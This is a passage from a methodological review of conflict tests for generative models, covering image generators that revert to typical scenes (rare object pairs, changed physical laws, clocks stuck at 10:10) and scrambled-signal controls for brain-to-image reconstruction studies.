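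This is a good way to find failures but not to measure how common they are, because only pairs that failed were included. Selecting pairs this way also makes remedies look better than they are. Zhao and colleagues tried giving SDXL, an open generator, only the easily lost concept during the early sampling steps and the full prompt afterwards. More than half of the 173 pairs then came out right at least once in 20 pictures, compared with none before. But an unmodified generator that gets a pair right 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and a 64% chance of at least one success in the next 20. A fair comparison would have needed 20 new pictures per pair from unmodified SDXL.

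In a 2023 comment in *The Lancet Global Health*, Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens described a widely discussed failure. They asked the generator Midjourney for Black African doctors treating suffering white children. In a set of more than 300 pictures, it nearly always made the children Black. Separate requests for the doctors and the children were a useful control, showing that Midjourney could draw each. The exercise covered one generator, which its makers have since replaced several times, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

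Zhao and colleagues found that in July 2024 the latest versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3 still did poorly on the tea cup when given a plain prompt, although a longer prompt written by GPT-4 helped DALL·E 3. In *Replace in Translation*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to scenes with up to five unlikely objects. Their own method, which starts from a common scene and replaces one object at a time, included 91% of the requested objects in two-object scenes and 45% in five-object scenes. They counted only which objects were present, so a missing tea cup scored the same whether or not a glass had replaced it.

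By 2026, open generators could draw most of these pairs. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* includes a test of ten open models on 113 pairs from LC-Mis, each matched with a common pair. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored each picture 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it had a minor fault and 0 if it failed. The models averaged 0.85 on the rare pairs and 0.97 on the common ones. An average of 0.85 means that Qwen3-VL rated between 70% and 85% of the rare-pair pictures correct, a great improvement on 0 out of 20. Some of the improvement may be due to how Zhao and colleagues selected the pairs, or to the pairs having been public since 2024.

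### CF-World and its changed laws

The same study's main test, CF-World, uses prompts for scenes in which a law of nature or society has changed. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios based on school-level physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology. Five of the researchers reviewed them and kept the 1,092 that at least two reviewers approved.

Each scenario has three prompts, making 3,276 prompts in all. In one scenario, the factual prompt describes a person wading in a swimming pool. The explicit prompt gives the water infinitely strong surface tension and includes the result, that the person stays on top of the water. The implicit prompt includes the changed law but not the result. The explicit prompt is the closest of the three to a conflict request.

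A vision-language model scores each picture from 0 to 1 on several questions. The weights are 12 to 16 for the main result, 7 to 9 for consistency with the rest of the scene, and 1 to 3 for general picture quality. With weights of 14, 8 and 2, a sharp picture of someone wading normally would score 2/24, or about 0.08, on the explicit prompt, so a generator that always reverts to the ordinary scene would score slightly above zero.

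If the factual picture scores below 0.5, the researchers set the scenario's other two scores to zero. They chose this threshold by asking people whether the main subject was recognisable in 150 factual pictures, most of them borderline. A threshold of 0.5 matched people's answers 94.0% of the time, compared with 82.7% at 0.4 and 86.0% at 0.6. The rule prevents a generator from getting credit for a strange pool when it can't draw an ordinary one. It also lowers the explicit scores of weaker generators, because a good explicit picture scores zero if the factual picture is bad.

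The researchers summarise the drop with a Prior Resistance Rate:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\bar{S}_{\text{explicit}}}{\sqrt{\bar{S}_{\text{factual}}}}$$

Here each *S̄* is an average score over all scenarios. Despite its name, this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of a prior. A generator that scores 0.49 on both kinds of prompt has no drop, yet its PRR is 0.49/0.7 = 0.70, the same as that of a generator that falls from 1.00 on ordinary prompts to 0.70 on explicit ones. If a generator became worse at ordinary scenes and stayed the same on explicit ones, its PRR would rise. The researchers describe PRR as a heuristic and treat the plain scores as their main results. For the ten open models, PRR adds little to the explicit score, because the two give almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.989).

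The table shows the plain scores for eight of the 14 models, as judged by Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL. The last three models are closed.

| Generator | Gemini: factual | Gemini: explicit | Gemini: implicit | Qwen: factual | Qwen: explicit | Qwen: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
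| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Every model scored lower on the explicit prompts, and the drop was much larger for the open models. The judges broadly agreed on the ranking. Gemini-3-Pro might have favoured Nano Banana Pro, which is also a Google model, but on the explicit prompts it also scored the other two closed models in the table 0.08 to 0.10 higher than Qwen3-VL did.

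Part of the drop may come from the instructions to the judges. For factual pictures, the researchers told Qwen3-VL to be balanced and allowed high scores despite minor flaws. For the other two levels, they told it to look for flaws and score harshly, because in early trials it had sometimes given high marks to pictures of the ordinary scene. This sensibly guards against a judge that shares the generator's prior, but a stricter judge would give lower scores even if the pictures were equally good.

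Two people also scored 1,000 pictures from Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2-dev. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The two people's scores had a kappa of 0.85. Against their average, Gemini-3-Pro's kappa was 0.706 and Qwen3-VL's was 0.760. On explicit prompts alone, these figures fell to 0.577 and 0.696. The model judges were least reliable on the pictures that matter most for a conflict test, but not unreliable enough to explain a drop from 0.83 to 0.48.

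### Is the large drop due to a class prior?

The tests with changed laws and rare pairs seem to lead to different conclusions about how strongly released models rely on what is typical. FLUX.2-dev's score fell from 0.83 to 0.48 with changed laws when Gemini-3-Pro was the judge, but only from 0.99 to 0.90 with rare pairs. In a further experiment that suggests why, the researchers wrote 198 prompts about simple symbols, covering 33 rules in ordinary and altered versions, such as gravity pulling left or up. Qwen3-VL judged all three tests, so the table uses its scores.

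| Test | Ten open models: ordinary | Ten open models: unusual | FLUX.2-dev: ordinary | FLUX.2-dev: unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed law, result described | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Rare pair of concepts | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Rule applied to simple symbols | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

With symbols, the models failed on ordinary rules nearly as often as on altered ones. A class prior can't explain the failures on ordinary rules, where the typical result is the correct one. The models evidently have trouble applying any rule stated in a prompt.

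CF-World's main test does not control for prompt complexity. Its factual prompt describes a familiar scene, while its explicit prompt adds a law, a change to that law and a result, so the two differ in complexity as well as in how typical the result is. A control prompt would state the ordinary law and describe the ordinary result at the same length as the explicit prompt. If generators also did badly on that prompt, much of the drop from 0.80 to 0.35 would be due to complexity.

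BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons in words before drawing, averaged 0.435 on explicit prompts over five sets of seeds, compared with 0.295 for ordinary BAGEL. These prompts already described the result, so the improvement from reasoning also suggests that BAGEL often fails to work out the requested picture from a complicated description.

These results don't rule out a prior. Many of the failed pictures show ordinary physics, such as a person sinking into the pool, as a generator following the prior would draw. But a generator that can't interpret the rule would probably draw the ordinary scene too. The symbols may also understate the effect, because a few shapes on a blank background probably have weaker defaults than a swimming pool. The rare pairs are better evidence about the class prior, since each request is short and has a common counterpart. On that evidence, the effect in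 recent open models is real but fairly small.

### Replacing names with descriptions

If the word "banana" makes a model draw yellow, describing a long curved fruit without naming it might make the fruit easier to colour blue. CF-World tested this by rewriting its explicit prompts, keeping the changed law but replacing the names of the main objects or attributes in the result with descriptions.

All ten open models improved, by amounts ranging from 0.01 for Janus-Pro-7B to 0.09 for FLUX.2-dev. The researchers concluded that names activate learned associations. They suggested that in diffusion models these associations belong to particular words, so rephrasing can partly avoid them, while in unified models, which handle text and pictures in one network, the associations lie deeper and survive rephrasing.

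The scores don't support that distinction. The four diffusion models gained 0.045 on average and the six unified models 0.032. Show-o2, a unified model, had the second-largest gain (0.06), while two diffusion models, SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image, gained only 0.02. When only the seeds changed, explicit scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.023, which is as large as many of these gains and larger than the difference between the two groups.

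An improvement in all ten models is unlikely to be chance, so the rewording probably helped. But the models all received the same reworded prompts, which may have been clearer, and a description gives the generator more information about what to draw than a name does. Rewording the factual prompts too would test this. If names cause trouble by bringing in typical attributes, replacing them should help on unusual scenes and make little difference on ordinary ones. Even if replacing names caused the whole gain, FLUX.2-dev's improvement of 0.09 is less than a quarter of its drop from 0.81 to 0.42.

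### Colours are easier to change than counts

Some attributes are much harder than others to change with released generators. The best data come from Wang and colleagues, who had Gemini edit ordinary pictures into unusual ones to test vision-language models. They kept a picture only if two people independently gave the intended answer and found the quality acceptable.

| Requested change | Pictures made | Accepted |
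|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 88.9% |
| Object facing up or down | 158 | 50.6% |
| Unlikely position relative to another object | 208 | 38.5% |
| Number of legs on an animal | 302 | 36.4% |
| All | 936 | 54.5% |

Requests for an oddly coloured animal are very similar to a request for a blue banana, and about nine in ten succeeded. Nearly two-thirds of the requests to change the number of legs failed. The failure rates are only upper bounds on the reversion rate, because people also rejected pictures that were blurred, ambiguous or badly cropped. Editing also differs from drawing from scratch because the original picture already shows the typical value, so an edit that changes nothing looks like a reversion.

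Leg counts are a poor test of the class prior unless the generator can count in general. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models for between 1 and 15 objects, such as chairs on a wooden floor, for which no number is typical. They made four pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one picture showed the right number. The best model, Google's Imagen-3, succeeded on 43% of prompts, so between 11% and 43% of its pictures were right. Success rates were roughly 60% to 80% for one to five objects and mostly below 10% for 11 to 15.

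These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may count better. But the pattern suggests that failures on different leg counts have different causes. The models often got six wrong with any object, so a failure to draw a six-legged spider may simply reflect poor counting. A failure to draw a three-legged dog is stronger evidence that a model defaults to what is typical of the class, because the models could usually draw three of something.

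### Clocks stuck at ten past ten

Clocks are the clearest test of whether released models follow a request that conflicts with what is typical. Watch advertisements nearly always show 10:10, so that time is strongly typical, and the angles of the two hands show whether a picture has the requested time.

In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested four older generators: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. They asked each generator for clocks showing all 48 quarter-hour times, in 20 styles of clock. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position.

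The requested time had little effect on the position of the clock hands. According to three automatic clock readers, the hands' average error was between 87.8 and 91.9 degrees. A generator that ignored the requested time would average 90 degrees whatever it drew, because the quarter-hours are evenly spaced around the dial. Requests for part of a pizza or pie also had little effect, with almost no correlation between the fraction in the prompt and the fraction in the picture.

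Yet most of the wrong clocks didn't show 10:10. In a separate sample of 1,000 pictures per model, 10:10 appeared on 33.7% of the readable clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 26.2% of those from Flux.1. The share was higher for two newer models, at 48.0% for Flux.2 and 47.0% for Google's Nano Banana. A request can therefore have no effect at all even when the reversion rate is moderate, if the generator's default is a mixture of several values.

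Güzelant and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,406 clocks covering almost every minute of the 12 hours, with 10:10 no more common than other times. When they gave the time as text, accuracy stayed below 1%. When a small extra network turned the angles of the hands into inputs for the text encoder, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on the reader. The main obstacle was probably converting the written time into hand positions. The old preference for 10:10 may have survived fine-tuning, but the version that received the angles started with the same preference and still drew most times correctly.

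### What current models can draw

*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) is the most recent broad test and used models available through a commercial platform on 7 October 2026. Every picture had to contain three clocks. A neutral request gave no time, and the conflict requests asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. One version of the conflict requests gave the times in digits, another described the position of each hand in words, and a third added a drawing of the three dials to the description.

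When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures from 52 models. The 20 newest models also received the conflict requests. They got all three clocks right in 34% of pictures when the request used digits, 30% when it used a description and 75% when it used the drawing. A repeat on another platform with 12 of the same models gave 54%, 50% and 81%. These scores were higher mainly because that platform lacked several of the weaker models.

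Two AI readers recorded where the hands pointed instead of naming the time, which should make them less likely to default to 10:10 themselves. They classified 96.0% of the clocks in the main test the same way. Nobody has checked a random sample of the agreed readings by eye, so shared errors could remain.

The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives results for eight of the 20.

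| Generator | Clocks at 10:10, no time requested | All three right: digits | All three right: description | All three right: with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.3 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
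| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro drew 10:10 almost every time when the prompt left the time open, but drew the right times whenever the prompt gave them in digits. A model can therefore have a strong default and still follow the prompt. Ideogram 4.5 seldom defaulted to 10:10 but never got all three clocks right from text alone, so a preference for 10:10 can't be its main problem. An aligned request for 10:10 would have shown whether the digits had any effect on what it drew.

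With digits, 43% of clocks were right and 25% showed 10:10. Three models, MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro, drew every clock at 10:10 regardless of the prompt, accounting for 81 of the 136 clocks that showed that time. Among the other 17 models, half the clocks were right, 12% showed 10:10 and 38% were wrong in some other way, for example with the hands swapped.

MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine with the drawing, so it can produce those times. In an earlier trial of all 52 models, six pictures had the requested time printed on the dial but the hands at 10:10, so the generator had clearly received the request. The drawing may also have made the task easier, because some models copied its plain, flat dial.

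OpenAI's two entries, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, got every clock right from text alone on both platforms, so the 10:10 problem is no longer universal. OpenAI announced that generation on September 8 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). It announced the successor on November 4 (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), four weeks after the clock test, so the results don't cover OpenAI's newest model.

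The other well-known failure is the full wine glass, which generators tended to draw partly empty however the prompt described it. Cazzaniga mentions this failure but measured only clocks. A model that follows requests about clocks may not follow requests about wine glasses, so the best current models need a separate wine glass test, with neutral requests and a control such as a full tumbler of water.

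## Removing or scrambling the conditioning signal

A tester can ask for a blue banana when the generator takes requests in words. When its input is a brain recording, which is a list of thousands of numbers, nobody knows which numbers to change to turn a yellow banana blue. The tester can instead corrupt the recording in a controlled way, such as by substituting the wrong one, and see whether the pictures get worse. If a picture made from the wrong recording matches the target as well as one made from the right recording, the recording did not produce the match.

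### From brain activity to a picture

The best-studied case is reconstructing what people see from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) divide the process into two steps. First, a translator, usually a linear regression, uses the voxels to predict features, which are the lists of numbers an AI model uses to represent a picture. A generator then turns the predicted features into an image.

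They examined two methods that use text-to-image diffusion models: StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both make a rough image from features that capture layout. A diffusion model then redraws it to fit predicted CLIP features, which mostly capture what the picture shows. The result can be a sharp, realistic giraffe even if the brain recording supplied only the species.

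### What each control isolates

| Control | What the tester does | What a lower score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Replaces the recording with random numbers | The output depends on the recording in some way |
| Shuffle across classes | Uses the recording for an item of any other class | At least the class gets through |
| Within-class swap | Uses the recording for another item of the same class | Something beyond the class gets through |
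| Bottleneck | Squeezes the recording into a few numbers | The score needs more than those few numbers |

Replacing the recording with random noise is the crudest control. The noise may be so unlike a real recording that the translator malfunctions, which would lower the score whether or not the translator normally uses the information in the recording. Swapping whole recordings avoids this problem because every input is still a real recording.

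Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, recommend running the trained system on mismatched recordings with the same random seeds as before. They call the resulting drop in score "neural dependence" and propose measuring it for swaps between and within categories. By contrast, retraining the system on scrambled pairs tests whether the original pairs contained anything to learn.

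Even a drop in score after a within-class swap may reflect only a single detail of the image. If the recording conveys only how bright a banana photograph was, swapping in the recording for a darker one could lower the score, although the generator supplied every other detail of the banana.

### A generator that knows only the class

Suppose people in a scanner look at 100 photographs, ten of each of ten kinds of fruit. A class-only generator identifies only the kind of fruit from the recording and always draws a typical specimen, much like the class-prior generator. The tester scores it by pairwise identification, which counts a reconstruction as correct if it is more similar to the photograph the person saw than to one other photograph, the distractor.

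Of the 99 possible distractors for a banana photograph, 90 show other fruits, and the generator beats all of them. The other nine show bananas, and it beats half of those by luck. Its score is (90 + 4.5)/99, or about 95%, although it has no information about the particular banana. Shirakawa and colleagues give the general formula for a large test set with *k* equally common categories:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\times 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q$$

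Here *q* is the accuracy when the distractor comes from another category. If *q* is 100%, the score is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten.

The next table compares this generator with a perfect one that reproduces the exact photograph corresponding to the recording. The comparison assumes that all photographs of one fruit are equally unlike those of any other fruit.

| Recording used | Class-only: any distractor | Class-only: same-fruit distractor | Perfect: any distractor | Perfect: same-fruit distractor |
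|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 95% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Another photograph of the same fruit | 95% | 50% | 95% | 44% |
| A photograph of another fruit | 45% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

Shuffling across fruits cuts both generators' scores to 45% with ordinary distractors, so it doesn't distinguish them. The score is below 50% because the picture now resembles all ten photographs of the wrong fruit. The within-class swap distinguishes them, but with ordinary distractors the perfect generator loses only 5 points, which a small study could easily miss. With distractors of the same fruit, the perfect generator loses 56 points. A tester should therefore combine the within-class swap with same-class distractors.

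### Familiar test pictures and collapsed predictions

Many reconstruction studies use the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has up to 30,000 recordings from each of eight people. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP text features of its photographs, they found only about 40 clusters and could describe most of them with a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test photographs overlapped heavily. For the test photographs they show, the training set contained others with very similar content and layout.

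Linear regression makes this overlap more serious. For a new recording, the predicted features are a weighted sum of the features of the *N* training pictures:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,y_i$$

Here *yᵢ* are the features of training picture *i*, and the recording determines the weights *mᵢ*. If the training features form a few tight clusters, the predictions tend to fall in or near those clusters, whatever the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". Zhang and colleagues add that with more training pictures than feature dimensions, a weighted sum could in principle reach any point in feature space, but the regression is still biased towards the main directions in which the training pictures differ.

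To test for collapse, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time, such as skiing, from the training data and tested the translator on recordings from that cluster. Its predictions fell into other clusters, and its accuracy at identifying the right cluster was often 0%, against a chance level of 1 in 40. Pairwise identification still often stayed above 50%, because a prediction that mistakes skiing for surfing is closer to skiing than to pizza.

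In a simulation with a fixed amount of training data, accuracy on a new cluster rose from 0% to the level for familiar clusters as the number of clusters increased. This agrees with Sethi and colleagues' results for drawings of shapes, where variety mattered more than the number of pictures.

Shirakawa and colleagues also tried the two methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from training. The test also includes simple geometric shapes, which are absent from training too. For a system trained on photographs, these shapes come close to a conflict request. Both diffusion-based methods produced realistic pictures that looked little like the shapes. An older method, iCNN, reproduced the shapes much more faithfully. It adjusts an image until its features match those predicted from brain activity.

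The success of iCNN shows that the recordings contained the shapes, so the newer methods lost that information somewhere between the voxels and the picture. Part of the loss occurs in the generator. When Shirakawa and colleagues supplied the true features of a photograph instead of features decoded from the brain, the diffusion-based methods still returned pictures with similar content but a different appearance. However, iCNN and Deeprecon come from the same laboratory as the critique.

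### Convincing pictures from scrambled recordings

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to it. To see how much this selection could achieve by itself, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values of each voxel separately across the test recordings. Each voxel kept its usual range of values, but the pattern across voxels no longer corresponded to any photograph. They then generated five images, picked the most similar, and still obtained convincing matches.

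Their example pictures show that scrambled recordings can produce good matches, but not how often they do. This is enough to show that a gallery of selected images is not evidence that a method reads the brain. Takagi and Nishimoto later used a fairer rule. They generated five images and showed three of them, chosen at random.

### Narrowing the signal

Scrambling removes all the information about an item at once. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead measured how reconstruction quality changes as the generator receives less information from the brain recording. They trained a linear map to compress about 14,000 voxels into a short list of numbers, and a second map to predict the generator's features from that list. Repeating this with lists of different lengths gives a curve of reconstruction quality against list length.

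With only 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser kept most of its performance on every measure they used.

| Measure | What it compares | Share of full performance with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | Overall similarity, trained on human judgments | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | Content | 95% |
| SSIM | Local structure and contrast | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | Brightness and colour at each point | 89% |

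Mayo and colleagues compared the system with a random baseline and a ceiling. For the baseline, they trained and ran it on random numbers instead of brain recordings, so its pictures reflected only what it had learned about the photographs. For the ceiling, they supplied the true features, as Shirakawa and colleagues did. The baseline was high and the ceiling surprisingly low, so better use of the brain recordings could raise the score only a little.

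A high baseline also inflates scores reported as a percentage of full performance. If random input scores 0.50, the full recording 0.60 and the narrowed one 0.57, the narrowed recording keeps 95% of the full recording's score but only 70% of its improvement over random input.

Mayo and colleagues conclude that these methods use very little of the brain signal. That is true relative to the size of the recording, but the part they use could still carry more than the class. The 50 numbers varied in about 16 independent ways. If each of those 16 could take just four distinguishable values, together they could separate more than four billion pictures, and three of them would be enough to name one of 40 clusters. A bottleneck shows how much signal a score requires, but finding out what that signal conveys still takes a within-class swap.

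### Identification among many candidates

In *Phantom Evidence* (2026), Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a result is evidence only to the extent that it would be unlikely if the method did not work. They measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the reconstruction reflects the brain signal divided by its probability if it doesn't. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and so do 90% of spurious ones. The ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so realism is very weak evidence. If 90% of genuine reconstructions can be matched to the right photograph among 100 candidates, but only 1% of spurious ones can, the ratio is 90. These figures are illustrative.

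The second ratio depends on the candidate photographs. If the 100 photographs show the ten fruits from the earlier example, a class-only generator narrows the choice to ten and picks the right one 10% of the time, so the ratio falls from 90 to 9. If all 100 show bananas, the class-only generator again picks the right one 1% of the time. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend distractors from the same category. They also recommend putting the scrambled control through the entire procedure, including any selection of the best image, because a control that skips the selection understates how often a spurious method succeeds.

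They consider the objection that convincing pictures will also become more accurate as models improve. They answer that this happens only if training rewards accuracy about the target as well as plausibility. They also concede that genuine methods can fail strict identification tests, that a clean control is sometimes impossible to build, and that their main example comes from their own earlier work.

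### Replies from those who defend the reconstructions

The sharpest dispute concerns a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima, who reconstructed pictures that people had imagined. In *FAQ (English)*, an undated page of replies to readers, the team reports 75.3% accuracy in pairwise identification of natural images, compared with 50.3% for the earlier iCNN method. They scored each method with the similarity measure that method uses to build its pictures, which they consider the fair way to compare them.

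In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) object that such scoring is circular. They reconstructed pictures from the predicted CLIP features alone. The results looked very different from the targets, yet identification accuracy was about 75% with CLIP similarity and close to chance with pixel correlation. They also found that removing the study's two main innovations made little difference, and they could not consistently reproduce the quality of its showcased pictures.

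The circularity objection is sound, but the 75% score still suggests that the recordings contained some information about the target, though perhaps only about the general kind of thing the person imagined. If they contained none, the predicted features would be no closer to the target than to the distractor on average, and even a circular score would be about 50%. Pixel correlation can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues report an earlier test of imagined shapes in which pixel correlation identified 51.9% of the reconstructions and human judges identified 83.2%.

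Human judges would thus have been a natural way to settle the matter. Koide-Majima's team replies that results from human judges vary with the evaluators, and that none of the five peer reviewers asked for a human evaluation. Variation between evaluators is a reason to use several and report how well they agree, rather than to use none.

Other researchers defend their reconstructions by pointing to detail. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) presents pictures that match an animal's pose and surroundings as well as its species, such as a bear in water or a grazing zebra, while acknowledging that details like pizza toppings may be wrong. A matching pose is good evidence only if it came from the recording, and the generator could supply the grazing pose itself because zebras in photographs often graze. Substituting a recording made while the person looked at a running zebra would show whether it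 did.

*Seeing Through the Brain* (2025) uses a more objective measure, in which a vision-language model answers questions about the original photographs by looking at the reconstructions. The model answered 60.5% correctly with the paper's new method, PRISM, compared with 57.7% for MindEye2 and 40.1% for Takagi and Nishimoto's method. This approach is promising because questions can test details that a class label doesn't determine. It needs a baseline, though, because a model can guess many answers from the question and the typical scene. Asking the same questions about reconstructions from swapped recordings of the same class would provide one.

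### From seen to imagined pictures

Zhang and colleagues compiled results from a benchmark in which 500 people chose which of two reconstructions better matched a target. The same system generated both, one from the brain recording for that target and the other from a different brain pattern, so a realistic style would not favor either one.

| Method | Seen pictures | Imagined pictures |
|---|---|---|
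| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.6% | 52.9% |

Every method except the last beat the 50% chance level, so the other five clearly used the recordings, even for imagined pictures. The three best methods on seen pictures scored within about a point of each other, but were up to 21 points apart on imagined ones, so a good score on seen pictures poorly predicts how a method handles a weaker signal. The imagined set also included concept words, which had no counterpart among the seen pictures, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

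This test shuffles across items rather than swapping within a class. The stimuli were a few simple shapes, complex scenes and concept words, so a rough idea of the content would often be enough to choose correctly. Zhang and colleagues also checked ten imagery studies against a ten-item reporting checklist. One study, which classified recordings rather than reconstructing pictures, fully reported a suitable scrambled control, and five others partly reported one. None of the reconstruction studies reported a within-category swap, and none of the ten reported how much its test stimuli overlapped with its training clusters.

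### Brain labels, true labels and scrambled labels

The most recent experiment, *EEGFaceSem* (2026), has both a scrambled control and an upper reference point. Ma, Davis and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) as 30 people watched computer-generated faces, each shown for half a second. In each block of 70 faces, participants silently noted the 20 that had a particular attribute, such as blond hair.

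Ma and colleagues trained a program to tell from the brain recordings whether a face had the attribute, and labeled each face by combining the program's predictions across everyone who had seen it. They then trained three versions of a face generator, one with these labels, one with labels assigned by hand, and one with randomly permuted labels. Each version drew pairs of faces that differed only in the requested label. An annotator who did not know which version had drawn a pair picked the face that showed the attribute more clearly or marked the two as the same.

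| Attribute | Brain-derived labels | Hand-assigned labels | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 87.5% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Smiling | 80.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Dark hair | 65.0% | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Young | 62.5% | 80.0% | 52.5% |
| Average of all eight attributes | 74.7% | 82.5% | 51.6% |

On average, the brain-derived labels achieved about three-quarters of the improvement over permuted labels that hand-assigned labels did. The generator's own tendencies can't explain this, because the permuted-label version used the same design and the same faces. The difference between brain-derived and hand-assigned labels was not statistically significant, but each version had only 40 judgments per attribute, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of labels are equally good.

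The experiment shows that brain activity can supply a usable attribute label, which is a narrower result than reconstruction. The brain response mainly shows that a person noticed a face they were looking for, and the program reduces it to a yes or no. The generator receives only that label, and no recording, when it draws a new face. The label contains no information about individual blond faces, so a swap within that class has none to disrupt.

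Because the faces followed one another without a pause, Ma and colleagues also checked whether a recording contained responses to neighbouring faces. They gave a simple classifier recordings from different times and had it predict whether the current face was a target. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random target face above a random non-target (chance is 0.5). The AUC was 0.72 with the current face's recording, 0.58 with the previous face's and 0.49 with one from ten faces earlier. The previous face's recording continued after the current face appeared. When they cut each recording off before the next face appeared, the AUC fell to 0.52 for the previous face's recording and 0.66 for the current face's.

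## Finding the cause of a failed conflict test

When a generator draws a yellow banana for "a blue banana", the class prior may have outweighed the request, but there are at least four other possible causes. The generator may never have learned to combine that fruit with that colour. It may not associate the word "blue" with the colour. It may be able to draw blue bananas, but only from a different kind of prompt. Or the sampling settings may have given the request too little influence.

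The cause matters because the remedy could be anything from changing a sampling setting, which takes seconds, to retraining, which can take weeks. Sakurai and Yamanishi point out that existing methods that change the training loss require training a new model from scratch for every target distribution.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

The tester should first rule out judge error and look at what the failed pictures show. If most show brown bananas or blueberries, the class prior is probably not the main problem. If most show ordinary yellow bananas, all five causes are still possible, and the tester needs further experiments.

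| Possible cause | Follow-up experiment | Result to expect if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The class prior outweighs the request | Use a stand-in without a typical colour, such as "a blue crescent-shaped toy", for the first few sampling steps, then switch to "a blue banana" | Blue bananas appear |
| The generator never learned the pair | Try every other experiment in this table, then train briefly on pictures of blue bananas | Only the training helps, although blue shirts and yellow bananas come out right |
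| The generator doesn't understand the request | Ask for a blue shirt, reword the request, or supply a colour sample | Blue shirts fail too, or a new form of request works for both |
| The ability exists but the prompt doesn't reach it | Exaggerate the requested colour, or push the network's internal signal towards blue | Blue bananas appear, but the same push fails on an early copy of the generator that hasn't learned the pair |
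| The sampling settings are too weak | Raise the guidance scale in stages, with the same seeds | Conflict accuracy rises steadily |

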